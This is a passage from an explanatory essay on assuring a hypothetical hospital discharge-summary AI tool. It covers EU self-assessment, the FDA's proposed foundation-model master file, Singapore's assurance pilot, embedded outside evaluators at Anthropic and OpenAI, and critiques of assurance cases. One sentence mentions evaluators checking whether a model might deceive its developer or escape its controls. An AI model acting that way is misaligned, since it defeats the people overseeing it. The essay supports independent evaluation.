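The system would help little with the discharge tool, because the tool has no public benchmark results to collect. The system also relies on other records, such as preregistrations, to document decisions made before a test, so its cards would not show whether a company had set its 2% limit in advance.

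NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations are advice on method. The discharge company could follow them for the fixed test it reruns to detect changes in its foundation model, but they are less relevant to its main evidence, which comes from clinicians reading drafts.

Yorke's record is the closest to what a hospital needs. It would show whether the company had dropped the stays on which its panel disagreed. But the record is only a proposal, and Yorke hasn't tested whether it leads to better decisions. The record also leaves out the evaluators' pay and access. The discharge company could use Yorke's fields as the first page of its assurance case and add its own acceptance criteria, a separate count of severe errors and the audit card's questions about evaluators. The result would still be short enough for a busy medical director to read.

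### When providers assess themselves

Even a complete report can be wrong or misleading. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers check their own systems and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and declare that the systems conform (Article 43(2)). Authorities can examine the documentation later, but no outsider has to approve it first.

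Some other systems must be assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products. Many medical devices already need this assessment under older EU law, and it generally covers any AI in them too. In some cases, notified bodies can also assess biometric systems, such as face recognition.

Self-assessment has some advantages. The provider usually knows the product best, the process is faster, and a false declaration can lead to penalties. But the provider also chooses the measure, the limit, the sample and the graders, and it gains from every choice that makes the product look better. A hospital can be in this position too because, as Yorke points out, a public body that builds a system on a bought-in model may itself be the provider.

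An outside evaluator could make the discharge company's test much more believable by regrading only some of the drafts. If the panel had missed six faulty drafts, the total would be 21, and Claim A would fail even if the errors were independent. An evaluator who graded a random 580 of the 1,485 drafts that the panel had passed would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those six. This would take one clinician about 190 hours, compared with 1,000 for the original grading. If the evaluator found none, the medical director could be much less worried about the panel's grading, though she would still have to consider the clustering.

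A successful assessment also doesn't settle whether a particular hospital should use the tool. Yorke notes that checking that a system meets the rules is different from approving a public body's use of it. The hospital may have unusual patients, or too few doctors to read the drafts properly.

### The FDA's proposed file on foundation models

An evaluator who examines a finished product may know little about the foundation model inside it. The product's maker may not know much either, since the model's developer often keeps the details secret. According to Yorke, even the UK's template for publishing details of AI in government lets public bodies leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf models.

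The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of a *foundation model device master file*. The developer would send information about its model directly to the agency, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application, and the FDA's reviewers could read the file. One file could serve many devices built on the same model. The agency already has a master file programme for other device components, so it wouldn't need a new procedure.

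Hall Render lists what a file might contain:

- the model's design and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which it fails
- results on health benchmarks, including for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates
- whether the model keeps logs that someone can audit

A file would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

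A lawyer quoted on the page for Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to how the FDA handles drug capsules. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug makers who buy them, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsules. The comparison explains the secrecy well, but it makes the file sound more informative than it would be. Although a chemist can learn a good deal about a capsule from its ingredients, nobody can work out from a model's design and training data how often the discharge tool will omit an allergy.

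The more useful entries are probably the known failures and the commitments about updates. If the file showed that a model often confuses similar drug names, reviewers could ask the discharge company to test for that. But only the FDA would be certain to read the file, so the company might never see the warning. Device makers should therefore also be told about the known failures, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

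Developers may not want to take part. The file would be voluntary, and the FDA's question about it, as quoted by Innolitics, mentions their "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells its model to millions of customers for writing emails and code gains little extra revenue from a few device makers. A list of the model's failures could also help people who sue the company, if they obtained it.

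*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 the year before. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the drop. It found developers especially secretive about training data and how people use their models after release.

Innolitics thinks some developers might disclose more to attract customers who need the FDA's approval. The agency could strengthen that incentive by asking for more testing from any device maker whose supplier has no file, which would give makers a reason to prefer suppliers that disclose more. The extra testing would also be justified because reviewers would know less about where to look for faults.

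### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has tried out independent testing of finished products. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it owns, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot brought together 17 organisations with generative AI products and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half of these were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. The products included an airport's chatbot, a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

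The pilot's rules avoided several weaknesses of benchmark reports. Each product had to be in use or being prepared for use. The testers had to examine the whole product and could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed it.

The organisations first chose the risks that mattered most to them, most commonly inaccurate or incomplete output. Testers rarely used existing benchmarks except to look for offensive or dangerous content. More often, they wrote test cases for the particular product, simulated unusual situations or attacked it. People and LLM judges did most of the grading, and many testers used both.

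Changi General Hospital's product, which was similar to the discharge tool, extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up checks based on clinical guidelines. Besides comparing the system's final answer with an expert's, the testing firm SoftServe added two tests. It compared the extracted facts with a correct list, then ran those facts through the guideline's decision rules to see what recommendation should follow. If the system recommended a colonoscopy in five years instead of three, these tests could show whether it had miscounted the polyps or misapplied the guideline. Ordinary scripts could do both comparisons, so they didn't depend on another language model's judgement.

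The foundation's report notes that a standard score for summaries may give every fact the same weight, even though a wrong number of polyps can make a whole colonoscopy summary useless. It also warns that two measures with the same name can test different things. Some "faithfulness" scores count statements that the source supports, while others count statements that it doesn't contradict. An invented allergy in a discharge summary would fail the first test but could pass the second if the notes never mentioned allergies.

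Finding suitable test cases was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 projects reported it. Changi General Hospital had old records, but experts still had to label them. Some testers also struggled to get access to products, or to experts who could say what a good answer looked like.

Many of the tests took only 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, so independent testing doesn't have to delay a product for long. But most tests used just a few hundred cases, which would rarely be enough to support a claim like Claim A. The foundation also didn't ask for the test results. The pilot therefore shows how firms can organise outside testing, but not how good the 17 products were or how many serious faults the testers found.

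An error in the report shows why testers need checking too. In a guest article, a co-founder of one testing firm writes that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would have only about a 63% chance of producing even one such failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. A buyer could easily take the smaller number on trust. Participants in the pilot asked for a scheme to accredit testing, and it would make sense for that scheme to start by checking basic statistics.

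### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

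OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements mainly concern model risks, such as whether a model might deceive its developer or escape its controls. They don't show how many of a hospital's discharge summaries contain a wrong dose. But the same terms would also suit an evaluator of the discharge tool. Someone with an employee's access could see tests the company ran but didn't report. Barring the company from vetoing the evaluator's report would matter just as much, because a company that can suppress a bad report will tend to publish only good ones.

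### Objections to assurance cases and outside checks

Evaluators usually depend on fees from the companies they judge, and a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one. For years, the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, but TÜV had also announced its visits in advance.

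The way evaluators are paid can make a large difference to how truthfully they report. In an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. Instead, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Hospitals could try a similar scheme, with suppliers paying into a fund and a public body choosing who tests each tool.

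Another worry is that private firms will end up setting public standards. BNP Paribas's dashboard scores models against COMPL-AI, which interprets the AI Act as 18 technical requirements. ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI wrote COMPL-AI, and they say it is not an official tool for checking legal compliance. LatticeFlow also sells testing and was a tester in Singapore's pilot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's call for the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry raises the same worry.

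Firms that test these products know things that regulators don't, and anyone can criticise COMPL-AI because it is public. Ignoring such work would be wasteful, and a public body can use it while still setting the limit on severe errors itself.

Assurance cases have their own weakness, because the author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

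The discharge company could make the same mistake if it assumed that a tool popular with doctors must be safe. To avoid this, it could ask someone who doesn't report to the sales team to write the column of doubts, and state in advance which results would make it withdraw a claim. Readers should also be suspicious of a case in which every claim holds without conditions. The medical director learns more from one that lists Claim B as unproven.

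A start-up with five employees can't easily pay for 1,000 hours of clinicians' time, and requiring it might leave the market to a few large suppliers. But if the supplier doesn't pay for testing, the cost falls on hospitals. If 20 hospitals each had two clinicians grade 100 drafts, they would spend more than 1,300 hours in total, and none would have enough cases to support Claim A. Sharing the cases and results would be cheaper. A small firm could also begin with two wards and a modest claim, then pay for a larger test once it has some customers.

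Finally, suppliers can design their tools to score well on any published test. A tool that copied all of a patient's notes into the summary would omit nothing, so it might do well on Claim A. But a family doctor would struggle to find the pending blood test in 30 pages. Fresh, secret test cases wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier could exploit the definition of an error without knowing the cases. An evaluator could guard against it by adding a check the supplier doesn't know about beforehand, such as a small trial of how family doctors act on the summaries.
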